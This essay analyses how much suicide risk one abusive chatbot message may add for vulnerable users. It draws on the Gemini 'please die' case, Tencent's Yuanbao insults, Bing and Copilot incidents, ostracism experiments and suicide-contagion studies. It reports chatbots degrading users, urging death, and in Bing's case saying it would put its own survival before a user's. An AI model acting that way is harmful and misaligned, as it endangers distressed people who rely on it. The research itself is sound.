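# How much harm can a single abusive chatbot message do to a vulnerable user?

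## What happened when chatbots abused their users?

People use consumer chatbots for homework, coding, advice and company. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies train these models to be polite, and the replies nearly always are. Occasionally, though, a chatbot insults a user without provocation, and in one well-documented case the reply urged the user to die. Some users are already at risk of suicide, and nobody has established how much danger a single abusive message adds for them.

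### The Gemini message of November 2024

The best-known case dates from 13 November 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's entry *Google's Gemini Allegedly Generates Threatening Response in Routine Query*. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the difficulties older adults face and how to prevent elder abuse. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reports that the exchange ran normally for about 20 questions, until he asked about children who grow up with their grandparents. Instead of answering, Gemini called him unimportant, unneeded and a burden on society, and ended with "Please die. Please."

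Reddy told CBS News that the reply scared him "for more than a day" (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). In a second CBS News interview, he described a racing heart and trouble sleeping in the days that followed (*Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*). He had used Gemini several times before without any problem, and he said he was lucky to have good people around him. His sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him, worried that the same words might be too much for someone "alone and in a bad mental place", perhaps already considering self-harm. Her brother's experience cannot show whether she was right, because he had company and support when he read the message.

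Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, that this one broke its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. The siblings thought "non-sensical" was far too mild. The word fits only in that the reply had nothing to do with the question, because its meaning was clear. In a separate statement on X, which Tom's Guide quoted in *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google said the reply appeared to be an "isolated incident specific to this conversation" and that it was disabling further sharing or continuation of the chat.

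Some Reddit users suspected that Reddy had manipulated Gemini into the reply. He denied it, and Google did not answer CBS News's questions about whether such manipulation was possible. The original Reddit post linked to the conversation, which is better evidence than the screenshots most such stories rely on. Later retellings have been less careful. Psychiatric Times (2025) described a bot that "agreed" with a student that he was a burden, which implies that he had said so first, but nothing in CBS News's reports suggests that he had. A reply that confirms a user's own despair may well do a different amount of harm from an unprompted one.

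### Yuanbao, and a handful of others

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, apologised twice in early 2026 for its chatbot Yuanbao. The first complaint came in January from a user with the handle Jianghan, who had asked for help with code for an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026) reports that Yuanbao called the request "stupid" and told the user to "get lost". The user said this happened twice within two hours, and The Star's *It's HAL out there* notes that the user posted screenshots and a screen recording. Tencent replied the next day that it had checked its logs and found that the user had done nothing to trigger the insults and that no employee had written them. It attributed them to "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". The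 Star describes one affected user, while TechNode wrote that several had shared screenshots.

The second complaint concerned a greeting picture that a man in Xi'an requested from Yuanbao on the eve of the Chinese New Year and kept revising. By his account in Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), he made about five requests and used no prohibited words. The last version had an obscene insult about his mother in place of the good wishes. Tencent blamed abnormal output in "multi-turn" conversations, those with several exchanges, and said it had corrected the fault.

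In a milder case later, in May 2026, a user of Feiya, a Chinese accounting app with a built-in chatbot, logged a purchase of clothes for their father, and the chatbot compared the clothes to funeral attire. The company apologised and cited a flaw in the model, according to the OECD's *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports.

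Microsoft's earlier cases are harder to classify. In February 2023 a user asked the new Bing chatbot when a film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, scolded the user for disagreeing and demanded an apology, according to Pringle (2023) in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*. The user had done nothing wrong, but the hostility grew out of an argument. Another Bing user, the engineering student Marvin von Hagen, had publicised a jailbreak, a way round the chatbot's restrictions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recounts that when he later asked Bing about himself, it called him a threat and said it would probably put its own survival before his.

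The most contested reports date from February 2024 and involve Copilot, Microsoft's successor product. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for replies without emojis, because emojis would cause "extreme pain". Copilot kept using them, then wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should end his life. The reply was encouraging at first, but then suggested that he might have nothing to live for. Microsoft said that users had deliberately crafted their prompts to get past its safety systems. Fraser said he had done nothing sneaky. Whether or not the prompts were crafted for that purpose, the user in each conversation appeared to be in distress, and Copilot's replies were hostile.

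In four of these cases, the company accepted that its model had produced the abuse, and the user appears to have done nothing to invite it. These were the Gemini message, the two Yuanbao episodes and the Feiya remark. The January Yuanbao case is the only one in which the company said its logs showed that the user was not at fault. No outside body is known to have checked those logs.

Four is certainly an undercount. These cases came to light because users complained, mostly in public posts with screenshots, and people who feel ashamed or desperate after such a message may be the least likely to complain. Companies seldom report these incidents either. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,001 AI incidents recorded between 2016 and September 2026, including the Gemini message. Of the 1,901 they could compare with the securities filings of the companies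 involved, the companies had reported fewer than 2%. The low figure is unsurprising because such filings are written for investors, but it means the public record depends almost entirely on users and journalists.

### How a language model comes to write abuse

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. This is called sampling. Models learn from text that includes online quarrels, bullying and cruel fiction, so abusive continuations start out with some probability. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a classification of harmful behaviour by companion chatbots, links toxic training text to replies such as "You're worthless".

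Each token a model chooses becomes part of the text it continues. A hostile opening therefore makes a hostile next sentence more likely, and the reply can grow into a fluent paragraph of abuse. This process requires no anger or intention towards the reader, even if the result looks personal.

Developers counter this with safety training, which is further training that makes abusive replies less likely. It doesn't eliminate them, and it works best in situations that resemble the training examples. Long conversations are hard to cover because the earlier text can vary in so many ways, and that text also influences the tone of later replies. In the companion chats that *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analysed, users were usually the first to turn abusive, and the chatbots played along with about 45% of sharp rises in harassment. Many companies also add an output filter, which checks each reply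 before the user sees it. Google says Gemini has safety filters, but they didn't stop the message to Reddy.

Google's and Tencent's public statements don't identify a mechanism, so any explanation of what went wrong in these particular conversations is conjecture. Tencent called the fault a "low-probability anomaly", which describes its frequency but not its cause. Pure chance also fits poorly with two insults in two hours. If every reply had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being hostile, and a user received 20 replies in a sitting, users who met one insult would outnumber those who met two by about 100,000 to one. It would then be odd for the first case to reach the press to involve two. Something in the exchange probably raised the odds. The first insult alone may have made the second more likely, if it was still part of the text that the model was continuing.

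PPC Land collected further hostile drafts from Gemini, posted two days after the original message by people who had continued the shared conversation. In one, Gemini answered a user's reluctance to die with more urging. One poster found that an extra space at the end of a message made the abuse frequent, and that waiting or changing accounts stopped it. If these posts are accurate, context mattered a great deal, but they are weak evidence about what caused the first abusive reply, because the conversation already contained that reply when people continued it. Reddy's questions about elder abuse may have introduced the vocabulary of cruelty earlier in the chat, but that is a guess. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) reports an industry analyst's suggestion that Yuanbao had picked up its rudeness from programmers' notes in its training data, which is also a guess. There is slightly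 better evidence that conversation length plays a part. Microsoft temporarily limited the length of Bing conversations after the episodes of 2023, and Tencent pointed to multi-turn use in February.

### One message, and what could follow from it

A *hostile output* is a chatbot reply that insults, threatens or degrades the user, or tells them to die. An *isolated hostile output* appears once, unprompted, in an otherwise ordinary conversation. The Gemini message is the clearest example. The January Yuanbao exchange is a borderline case because it contained two insults.

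A *sustained harmful exchange* is a conversation, or a series of them, in which a chatbot repeatedly reinforces despair, delusion or a plan to die, even if it sounds affectionate. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of long delusional conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. According to complaints by families who have sued chatbot companies, long conversations also preceded their relatives' deaths. Evidence about such exchanges does not apply directly to a single unprompted insult.

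A *vulnerable user* is a person whose present state or history raises their risk of suicide or self-harm, whether or not they have told the chatbot. Including people who have not told the chatbot matters because the reader Sumedha Reddy had in mind could have typed the same homework questions as her brother.

The possible consequences form a ladder, in order of gravity:

1. Brief distress: fear, anger or humiliation that fades within a day.
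2. Lasting distress: the same feelings for longer than that, often with poor sleep or difficulty working.
3. Withdrawal from help: the person stops confiding in others, or gives up on a helpline, a clinician or another source of support.
4. Suicidal ideation, new or worse than before: thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan.
5. Self-harm or a suicide attempt.
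6. Death by suicide.

A person can reach a higher rung without passing through every rung below it. Reddy's account places him on the second rung. The reports on Yuanbao describe users who were annoyed and offended, which suggests the first rung, though no reporter seems to have followed up with them.

Two measures describe how far a message moves people up this ladder. Absolute risk is the probability of an outcome, and relative risk is how many times as likely the outcome becomes after an exposure. In an invented example, 1 in 10,000 users without known risk factors and 100 in 10,000 vulnerable users develop new suicidal ideation in the month after an ordinary chat. If a hostile message doubles the risk for everybody, the figures rise to 2 and 200. The relative risk is 2 in both groups, but the message adds one case per 10,000 people in the first group and 100 in the second. A claim that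 something "doubles the risk" is therefore hard to interpret without the starting risk.

Let *p*₀ be the chance that a user reaches a given rung within a set period after a conversation in which every reply was ordinary. Let *p*₁ be the chance for the same user after the same conversation with one hostile message in place of an ordinary reply. The question is how large the relative risk, *p*₁/*p*₀, and the added absolute risk, *p*₁ − *p*₀, are. The comparison with an ordinary reply is essential because some vulnerable users would come to harm in that period whatever the chatbot wrote, so a death that follows a message was not necessarily caused by it. The answer will differ by rung. For brief distress the increase must be large, since ordinary replies rarely cause it. For the upper rungs, even the rough size of the increase is not obvious.

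No study has measured either quantity directly. A straightforward experiment would mean sending abuse to people at risk of suicide, which no ethics committee would approve. An observational study would have to link companies' chat logs to records of what later happened to the users, and it would need far more hostile messages than the handful on record. Any estimate has to come from similar exposures that researchers have been able to study, such as news of a suicide, a clinician's careless remark or abuse from strangers online.

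## How can one hostile sentence hurt, and does it matter that a machine wrote it?

An insult can raise someone's risk of suicide only by changing their state of mind, such as how they see themselves or how alone they feel. Psychologists have several theories about which states of mind raise the risk. The one closest to the wording of the Gemini message is the interpersonal theory of suicide, which Thomas Joiner introduced in 2005. *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, 2010) develops it in detail.

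### Burden, belonging and capability

In the theory, the desire to die and the capability to act on it have separate causes. Desire arises from two states of mind. *Perceived burdensomeness* is the belief that others would be better off if one were dead. *Thwarted belongingness* is an unmet need for connection, which people feel as loneliness or as having no place among others. The two often occur together, but not always. Van Orden and colleagues imagine a prisoner whose wife and children visit every month. He may feel loved and still believe that his family would be better off without him. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, a systematic review, sets out a version of the theory in which these states of mind lead first to a passive wish to be dead. An active desire to die can follow if the person also loses hope that anything will change.

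*Acquired capability* is a lowered fear of death and a raised tolerance of pain. People acquire it through painful or frightening experiences, such as childhood abuse, combat and especially earlier suicide attempts. This would explain why only a small minority of those who think about suicide go on to attempt it.

On this account, a single message could increase someone's desire to die but could hardly give them the capability to act on it. Its effect would be suicidal ideation, the fourth rung of the ladder, and most people would go no higher. Someone who has attempted suicide before may already have the capability, so the same message would put them in more danger.

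### How closely the Gemini message fits

Gemini's reply to Vidhay Reddy called him a burden on society, which is perceived burdensomeness almost word for word. It also called him unimportant and unneeded. Van Orden and colleagues count feeling unwanted or expendable as a sign of perceived burdensomeness, but these words also come close to thwarted belongingness, because they imply that the reader has no place among other people. The reply ended with "Please die," and Van Orden and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which the belief that someone wished them dead distinguished suicidal people from others.

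However, a match in content does not prove an effect, because the theory concerns what people believe about themselves, and people do not believe everything they read. Van Orden and colleagues propose that burdensomeness becomes dangerous when people feel they are a burden on everyone who matters to them and hate themselves for it. The message refers to "society" rather than to a partner or parent, and a chatbot that has received only homework questions has no information about how a user's family feels. One paragraph is unlikely to bring someone to that dangerous state if they are far from it. It could do so for someone who is already close, because burdensomeness varies over time and the message could arrive on a bad day. For someone already in that state, the message would repeat what they believe, and it is an open question whether the repetition would make matters worse.

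The evidence for the theory is mixed. Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *The interpersonal theory of suicide*, pooled results from 122 samples. Burdensomeness combined with thwarted belongingness was associated with suicidal ideation, and the two combined with capability for suicide were associated with more past attempts. Both associations were modest, and other combinations of the same variables predicted risk about as well. Most of the studies also questioned people only once (92.3%, according to *Daily Meaning in Life Buffers the Within‐Person Relationships Between Perceived Burdensomeness*). Such studies cannot show whether feeling like a burden leads to suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts make people feel like a burden, or depression causes both.

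Perceived burdensomeness has better support than the rest of the theory. Ma and Batterham's *A systematic review of the predictions of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory* found that the link between burdensomeness and suicidal ideation was the most robust effect they examined, though many of the studies relied on students. *Beyond diagnostic categories*, a review of research on university students from 2021 to 2025, found the same link in eight studies but did not conclude that it confirmed a causal mechanism.

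Studies that survey the same people repeatedly in daily life come closer to the timescale on which a message would act. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Harm Thoughts and Behaviors*, a review of such studies, found conflicting results on whether thwarted belongingness comes before suicidal thoughts. The evidence for burdensomeness was somewhat stronger, as it predicted later suicidal thoughts or urges in several studies, although in one it predicted only how long the thoughts lasted.

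*Testing the predictions of the interpersonal-psychological theory of suicide* reports that, among 194 women with cancer, burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness each had a correlation of about 0.5 with passive suicidal ideation and together accounted for 28% of the variation in it. If the whole correlation were causal, which is a generous assumption, and a hostile message raised a reader's sense of being a burden by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ), passive ideation would rise by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The fifth is an invented figure, but the calculation shows how an effect shrinks at each step. The result is an average, and a small average rise can hide a large one in the few people who were already near the threshold.

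### When a computer does the excluding

The theory leaves open whether a machine's words can change how people feel about their place among others. Much of the relevant evidence comes from Cyberball, a simple ball game described in *Ostracism*, a review of research on exclusion (Williams, 2007). A participant sits at a computer and believes that two other people are playing over the internet, but a program controls both of them. The experimenters explain that the game is only an exercise in mental visualisation, so it does not matter who catches the ball. Included participants get the ball about a third of the time, while excluded ones usually get it once or twice at the start and then never again. After 30 to 50 throws, participants rate their mood and four needs: belonging, control, self-esteem and a sense of meaningful existence.

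Williams puts the typical effect of exclusion on these ratings at between 1.0 and 2.0. If these are standard deviations, as is usual, even an effect of 1.0 is large for a game that lasts a few minutes, because it means that the average excluded player feels worse than about 84% of included players.

Zadro, Williams and Richardson tried to make the exclusion so trivial that it would stop hurting. In the first study of *How low can you go?* (2004), some participants believed they were playing against a computer. Exclusion lowered their satisfaction of all four needs about as much as it did for participants who thought the other players were human. In the second study, the experimenters also told some participants that the other players, human or computer, were following a script. Exclusion was about as unpleasant for these participants, even though they had no reason to suspect malice.

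Williams explains such results by evolution. For early humans, overlooking a real exclusion from the group could be fatal, while a false alarm did little harm, so people evolved to react to the slightest hint of exclusion. Other experiments in his review fit this explanation. Participants were distressed at being excluded even when the other players supposedly leaned towards the views of the Ku Klux Klan, or when every catch cost them 50 cents.

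However, when Law and Williams removed the game's human features and stopped asking participants to visualise the scene, exclusion distressed only participants who imagined that the players had a will of their own. A chatbot is very different from that bare version of the game because it writes fluent sentences addressed to the user. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) name language as a key reason why people treat machines as social beings. They also note that people may not treat desktop computers this way. If familiarity is the reason, people who have used chatbots daily for years may react less strongly than the 2004 participants did to their computer opponents.

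The finding that humans and computers hurt people equally also deserves some caution, because a small study can miss a real difference. In *The Effect of the Physical Presence of Co-Players on Perceived Ostracism* (Weschke and Niedeggen, 2013), 15 people played with two others in the same room, and 15 played with supposed strangers online, whom most suspected of being computer-generated. Receiving the ball less often lowered people's sense of belonging by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale in the first group and 1.3 in the second. The difference between the groups was not significant, but with 15 people in each, only a very large difference would have been. An early brain response to catching the ball did differ between the groups, so the presence of real people had some effect that the questionnaires did not detect.

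### Robots and chatbots that reject people

Later experiments replaced the players on the screen with virtual characters and then with physical robots. Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Excluded by Robots*, report that people who knew they were playing with virtual humanoid characters reacted much as players of the original game do. Their own experiment used two robots that looked nothing like people. One resembled a desk lamp, and the other was a ball that rolled on a dome. Each of 36 young adults played with both robots for about five minutes and received roughly 10%, 33% or 75% of the throws. The 12 who received 10% reported a worse mood and a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence than those who received an equal share (33%), but their self-esteem was not significantly lower.

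In the interviews afterwards, which were more revealing than the ratings, one excluded participant reported feeling "meaningless", and another wondered, "maybe I did something wrong". Several were surprised to feel this way even though they knew they were dealing with machines.

Being left out of a game is still very different from reading that one should die. Williams defines rejection as an explicit declaration that a person is not wanted, which describes the Gemini message better than exclusion does. However, he found almost no research showing that rejection and exclusion have different consequences. Erel and colleagues mention one experiment in which a robot played Connect 4 with participants and then told some of them that it did not want to play with them again. Those participants reported a significant drop in self-esteem compared with participants it had not rejected.

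Rudeness is harder to study, partly because researchers are reluctant to expose people to it. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using 24 students as observers instead of targets. The students sat beside an actor while a robot waiter served them, politely in some scenes and with remarks such as "are you blind?" in others. They generally disliked the rude robot, but thought its behaviour was more justified when the actor had been rude first. An unprovoked insult from a chatbot has no such justification, so some users may look for one in their own behaviour, as Erel's participant did.

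*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) collected survey accounts from 283 people with experience of mental health problems, all of whom had felt some psychological harm from using a chatbot. Their complaints included disrespectful replies, misinformation, emotional insensitivity and refusals to help. One person described a reply as "borderline offensive" and felt worse afterwards, as though lacking support, "even support from a fictional AI agent". Because the survey included only people who reported harm, it cannot show how common such reactions are, but it does show that some people with mental health problems take a chatbot's tone personally.

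The laboratory studies tested a different population from the vulnerable users considered here. Weschke and Niedeggen tested healthy volunteers recruited around a university. In *Ostracism via virtual chat room*, Donate, Marques and colleagues (2017) excluded some women from a text conversation with supposed strangers, which is much closer to a chatbot exchange than a ball game is. However, they turned away anyone with a history of psychiatric treatment or a high depression score. That was responsible, but it removed the people who matter most here. Among the 54 women who remained, those excluded from the conversation averaged 1.61 for anger on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.08 for those included. The difference was statistically clear, but most of the excluded women were barely angry.

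### How long the hurt lasts

Williams divides the response to exclusion into stages. The immediate pain is much the same for everybody, whatever their self-esteem, loneliness or social anxiety. People soon begin to interpret what happened, asking who did it, why, and whether it matters, and at this stage their personality and circumstances begin to affect how they respond. Most people find an interpretation that eases the pain. When exclusion continues for a long time, people lose the ability to do this and can come to feel helpless and despairing.

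This sequence may explain why socially anxious or depressed people would recover more slowly even if the first shock is no greater for them. A socially anxious person already expects others to judge them harshly, so an insult seems to confirm that expectation. A depressed person finds harsh statements about themselves more believable and has less energy to argue with them. Williams also reviews research on rejection sensitivity, which develops in people who have been repeatedly rejected. They expect rejection and tend to perceive it even where it may not exist. Such a person might keep thinking about a hostile message long after another user had dismissed it.

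Laboratory studies are poorly suited to measuring the whole course of recovery, because experimenters usually take measurements within minutes and then explain the deception. That explanation is itself a treatment, and a user alone with a chatbot doesn't get it. Erel and colleagues let their excluded participants try the friendlier versions of the game and checked that everyone left in a good mood.

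Outside the laboratory, recovery can take much longer. Reddy took days to recover, even with support. In the survey by Chandra and colleagues, the effects lasted a few days in 34.1% of cases, a few weeks in 27.6%, and up to a year or more in 7.6%. Those figures cover every kind of complaint and come from people recalling experiences they had already judged harmful. They show that distress can last a long time after a chatbot conversation, but not that one rude reply can cause it.

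### Why a machine's words might hurt less, or more

A machine's words may hurt less because there is no malice behind them. A chatbot also has not spent years getting to know the user and, unlike a school bully, does not usually come back the next day. A user who understands this can dismiss the insult as a malfunction. There is also some evidence that people respond less strongly to machines in general. Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019), in *Mobile Health Interventions*, reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers, confided in them and felt loyal to them, and concluded that such reactions are consistent but weaker than reactions to humans.

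One experiment in that review complicates the argument. Participants played a guessing game with a computer that praised their suggestions. Some were told beforehand that the praise was preprogrammed and had nothing to do with what they wrote, but it cheered them up as much as it did the participants who thought it was sincere. An insult that people know is empty can presumably hurt them too, at least for a moment. The Cyberball findings with scripted players also suggest this.

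Chandra and colleagues found that people came to chatbots expecting impartial and accurate answers. This could make an insult hurt more, because a verdict from a source that seems impartial is harder to dismiss as spite. Williams describes experiments that offer a parallel, although they didn't involve a chatbot. Participants completed a personality test and received accurate feedback on how introverted or extraverted they were. The experimenters then told some of them, chosen at random, that they were the type to end up alone later in life. The accurate feedback made the invented prediction credible, much as 20 ordinary answers about elder care might lead a user to trust what follows. But an abrupt insult is so out of place that it may destroy that trust.

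The participants who were told they would end up alone typically reported no change in mood. The researchers suggested that the news had numbed them, and Williams compares this proposed numbness to the emotional flatness that precedes some suicide attempts. That interpretation is disputed because other studies find that exclusion makes people more alert to social cues. Still, the possibility of numbness is a reason not to treat a user's calm reply to a hostile message as proof that the message did no harm.

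The user's attachment to the chatbot matters too, and the interpersonal theory helps to explain why. A chatbot's opinion doesn't determine whether someone who uses it to fix code feels like a burden, but it may come close to doing so for a lonely person who talks to it every night. A participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues described talking to a chatbot as "the only way I was being heard". Rejection by such a chatbot could deepen thwarted belongingness in a way that an insult from a homework tool would not.

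A user who reads the message alone is spared public humiliation, but also has nobody there to call it absurd, unlike Reddy, whose sister was beside him.

The evidence suggests that knowing a machine wrote the message does little to reduce the hurt in the first few minutes and matters mainly afterwards, when the user decides what the message meant. A well-informed user with friends to turn to can dismiss it as a malfunction. Someone who is depressed, isolated or attached to the chatbot is less likely to manage that, so knowing a machine wrote it probably protects vulnerable users least.

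## What does research on suicide contagion say about a single exposure?

Research on suicide contagion mostly counts deaths, a far more severe outcome than the hurt feelings measured in the exclusion experiments. Researchers study whether suicides become more frequent after publicity about a suicide, and they call such a rise the Werther effect. The name comes from Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero dies by suicide. Reports at the time linked the book to a wave of suicides among young men across Europe.

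The sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted in 1897 that some people were open to suggestion, but he thought imitation too rare to affect a country's suicide rate. In 1974 David Phillips found that suicides rose after the *New York Times* published stories about them, and he called this the Werther effect. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 98 original studies on the question. Of these, 69 found a harmful effect, 16 found none, four found a protective one and nine had mixed results. This tally counts small and large studies equally and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

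### How researchers measure it

Most of these studies have no data on whether the people who died had seen the news. Researchers compare the number of suicides in the days or weeks after the publicity with the number expected without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a rate ratio, so a ratio of 1.13 means 13% more suicides than expected.

The expected number of suicides depends on how it is estimated. Phillips averaged the figures for the same month in the year before and the year after. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018) used a model fitted to 15 years of monthly counts to account for the seasonal pattern and long-term trend. For the United States in August 2014, when Williams died by suicide, Phillips's method gives 3,746 expected suicides and the model gives 3,586. The actual number was 4,003, so the excess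 is 257 by Phillips's method and 417 by the model.

### The pooled results

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, combined the results of many such studies. They began with 8,823 references, read 143 papers in full and kept 31. Each study had to count deaths by suicide before and after news about a real suicide, over no more than two months. They excluded studies of a single group, such as teenagers, because the results might not hold for the whole population. They rated none of the 31 at low risk of bias and based their main results on the 20 at moderate risk.

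| Exposure | Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News of a celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| News of the method a celebrity used | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| One more news report about suicide of any kind | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

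Results vary across the celebrity studies far more than chance would explain. The ratios run from 1.05 to 2.34, and I², the usual measure of this variation, is 83.5%, meaning that about five-sixths of it reflects real differences between the studies. The results differ partly because different kinds of celebrity died. The ratio was 1.17 in studies of entertainers and 1.08 in studies of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians that most people had probably never heard of. The figure of 1.13 is thus an average over very different events, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues write that no single true effect exists.

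The estimate may also be too high. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and the pattern of results suggested that some were missing. Adding the studies at serious risk of bias lowered the ratio to 1.10, as did keeping only one of the three studies about Robin Williams.

The last row of the table looks like the best guide to a single exposure because it concerns one additional report, and its ratio is almost exactly 1. However, four of its five studies came from Taiwan or Hong Kong, and all five grouped together reports of every kind. Some of these reports may have done harm, while others, such as stories of people coping with a crisis, may have prevented deaths. The celebrity results reflect weeks of coverage that many people could hardly avoid, rather than a single exposure.

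### One death, four countries

Robin Williams died on 11 August 2014, and news organisations around the world covered his death at length. Fink and colleagues expected 16,849 suicides in the United States from August to December, but there were 18,690, an excess of 1,841. They report this as a 9.85% increase, dividing the excess by the actual number of suicides. Relative to the expected number, the increase is 10.9%. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found rate ratios over the first two months of 1.14 for the United States, 1.16 for Australia and 1.25 for Canada.

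Two findings support a link between the publicity and the excess deaths in the American case. When Fink and colleagues applied the same model to the autumn of 2013, its predictions were close to the real figures, so the excess a year later was probably not caused by a flaw in the model. Deaths by the method reported in the news also rose by 32%, compared with 3% for all other methods combined. But monthly deaths stayed near the top of the predicted range throughout 2015, long after the coverage had peaked, so something else may also have been raising the number of deaths.

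By contrast, England and Wales had no statistically significant excess over the same five months, with 2,051 suicides against an expected 1,949 (Pitman, Fink and Whitley, 2021, *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*). Pitman and colleagues suggest several explanations, all of which they call speculative. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where his film *Mrs Doubtfire* took $0.55 per head, compared with $0.84 in the United States and Canada. British reporting may have been more restrained, although British journalists sharply criticised it at the time. Middle-aged men may also have had better access to support.

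The British result does not rule out a smaller Werther effect. The count was 5% above the expected number, and the model's margin of error was wide. For October alone, anything from 355 to 435 deaths fell within that margin, so a real rise of a few per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Suicide among friends and family

Studies of people who knew someone who died by suicide or attempted it report much larger figures, usually as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events, an odds ratio is nearly the same as a relative risk.

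*Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt* (Hill, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) pooled 34 studies covering almost 14 million people. People exposed to the suicide of a relative, friend or acquaintance had 3.23 times the odds of dying by suicide (95% confidence interval 2.32 to 4.51) and 2.91 times the odds of an attempt (2.01 to 4.23). The link with suicidal ideation was weaker and could have been due to chance, but only two studies had examined it.

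A newer review by Gavan and colleagues (2026) looked only at friends, peers and acquaintances, not families. *Can You ‘Catch’ Suicide?*, a National Elf Service summary of the review, reports that exposure to other people's suicidal thoughts or behaviour was associated with 2.77 times the odds of having such thoughts or behaviour oneself. The odds ratio was 3.22 for friends and 2.21 for peers, but the link was not significant for acquaintances. The review also found no significant link with death by suicide. Most of the studies questioned people only once, and the reviewers rated only seven as good.

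Confounding is a serious problem for all these figures, because people who know someone who died by suicide differ from other people in many ways. Relatives share genes, homes and hardships. Friends often choose each other because they are alike, and they may face the same bullies or bad school. These similarities could produce a high odds ratio even without contagion. Hill and colleagues could pool only unadjusted figures, which make no allowance for such differences, and they write that their results cannot establish cause.

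*Social Exposure to Suicide Attempts May Raise Suicide Risk in Youth*, in Psychiatric News, reports on a study that Mitchell and colleagues published in August 2026. They followed 2,098 people aged 13 to 22, none of whom had attempted suicide before, for two years. Those who had recently learned of an attempt in their social network were 2.78 times as likely to go on to attempt suicide themselves. Adjusting for depression lowered this only to 2.43, so depression explains little of the link. The surveys did not ask about peer conflicts or the quality of friendships, which could explain more.

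In the same study, exposure did not predict new suicidal ideation. Together with the weak result for ideation in the review by Hill and colleagues, this suggests that another person's suicidal behaviour mainly affects people who already have suicidal thoughts, by making them more likely to act on them. Gavan and colleagues found a link between exposure and suicidal thoughts, but mostly in studies that cannot show whether the exposure or the thoughts came first. If the interpersonal theory is right, a hostile message should instead add to the desire to die.

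Repeated exposure also appears to matter. In one study that Hill and colleagues included, the odds of an attempt were 3.8 times as high among people who had lost one relative to suicide and 9.8 times as high among those who had lost two or more. Families with several suicides probably differ from others in other ways too, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of additional deaths.

### Why publicity might lead to deaths

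Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues discuss three mechanisms of suicide contagion. Readers may identify with the person who died, especially if they admire or resemble that person. News about a method may bring it to the mind of someone already considering suicide. Frequent reports may also make suicide seem an acceptable response to trouble.

Some of the best evidence for identification with the person who died comes from South Korea. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, examined daily deaths around 13 celebrity suicides between 2005 and 2018. In the ten days after the news, suicides averaged 19% above the expected level. Both men and women reacted more strongly when the celebrity was of their own gender. Ha and Yang found no increase after celebrities died of illness or in accidents, so something about the news of a suicide must matter beyond grief for an admired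 person.

Resemblance seems to matter less when the person who died is not famous. *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting* (Emura, Kanata and colleagues, 2025) compared admissions to a Tokyo hospital after suicide attempts in the week before and the week after newspapers reported a suicide. It covered 676 incidents, few of which involved anyone famous. The age and sex of the person who died were not detectably associated with changes in admissions of men or women, or of younger or older patients. The only associations were with particular methods, and some of those were negative. The study included only 1,081 such admissions, all at one hospital, so it could have missed small effects.

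The evidence on method is the most direct, because deaths by the reported method rise more than deaths overall. These may not all be additional deaths, since some people may have changed their method after deciding to die. Normalisation has the least direct support of the three, because it would predict that the effects of ordinary reports add up, but the pooled effect of one more report is close to zero.

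### How far the analogy holds

A hostile message gives the reader nobody to imitate. The Gemini message did not mention anyone who had died, so identification cannot have played a part. It also did not describe a method, so the ratio of 1.30 does not apply to it. A chatbot message that did describe a method would be a different and more serious failure.

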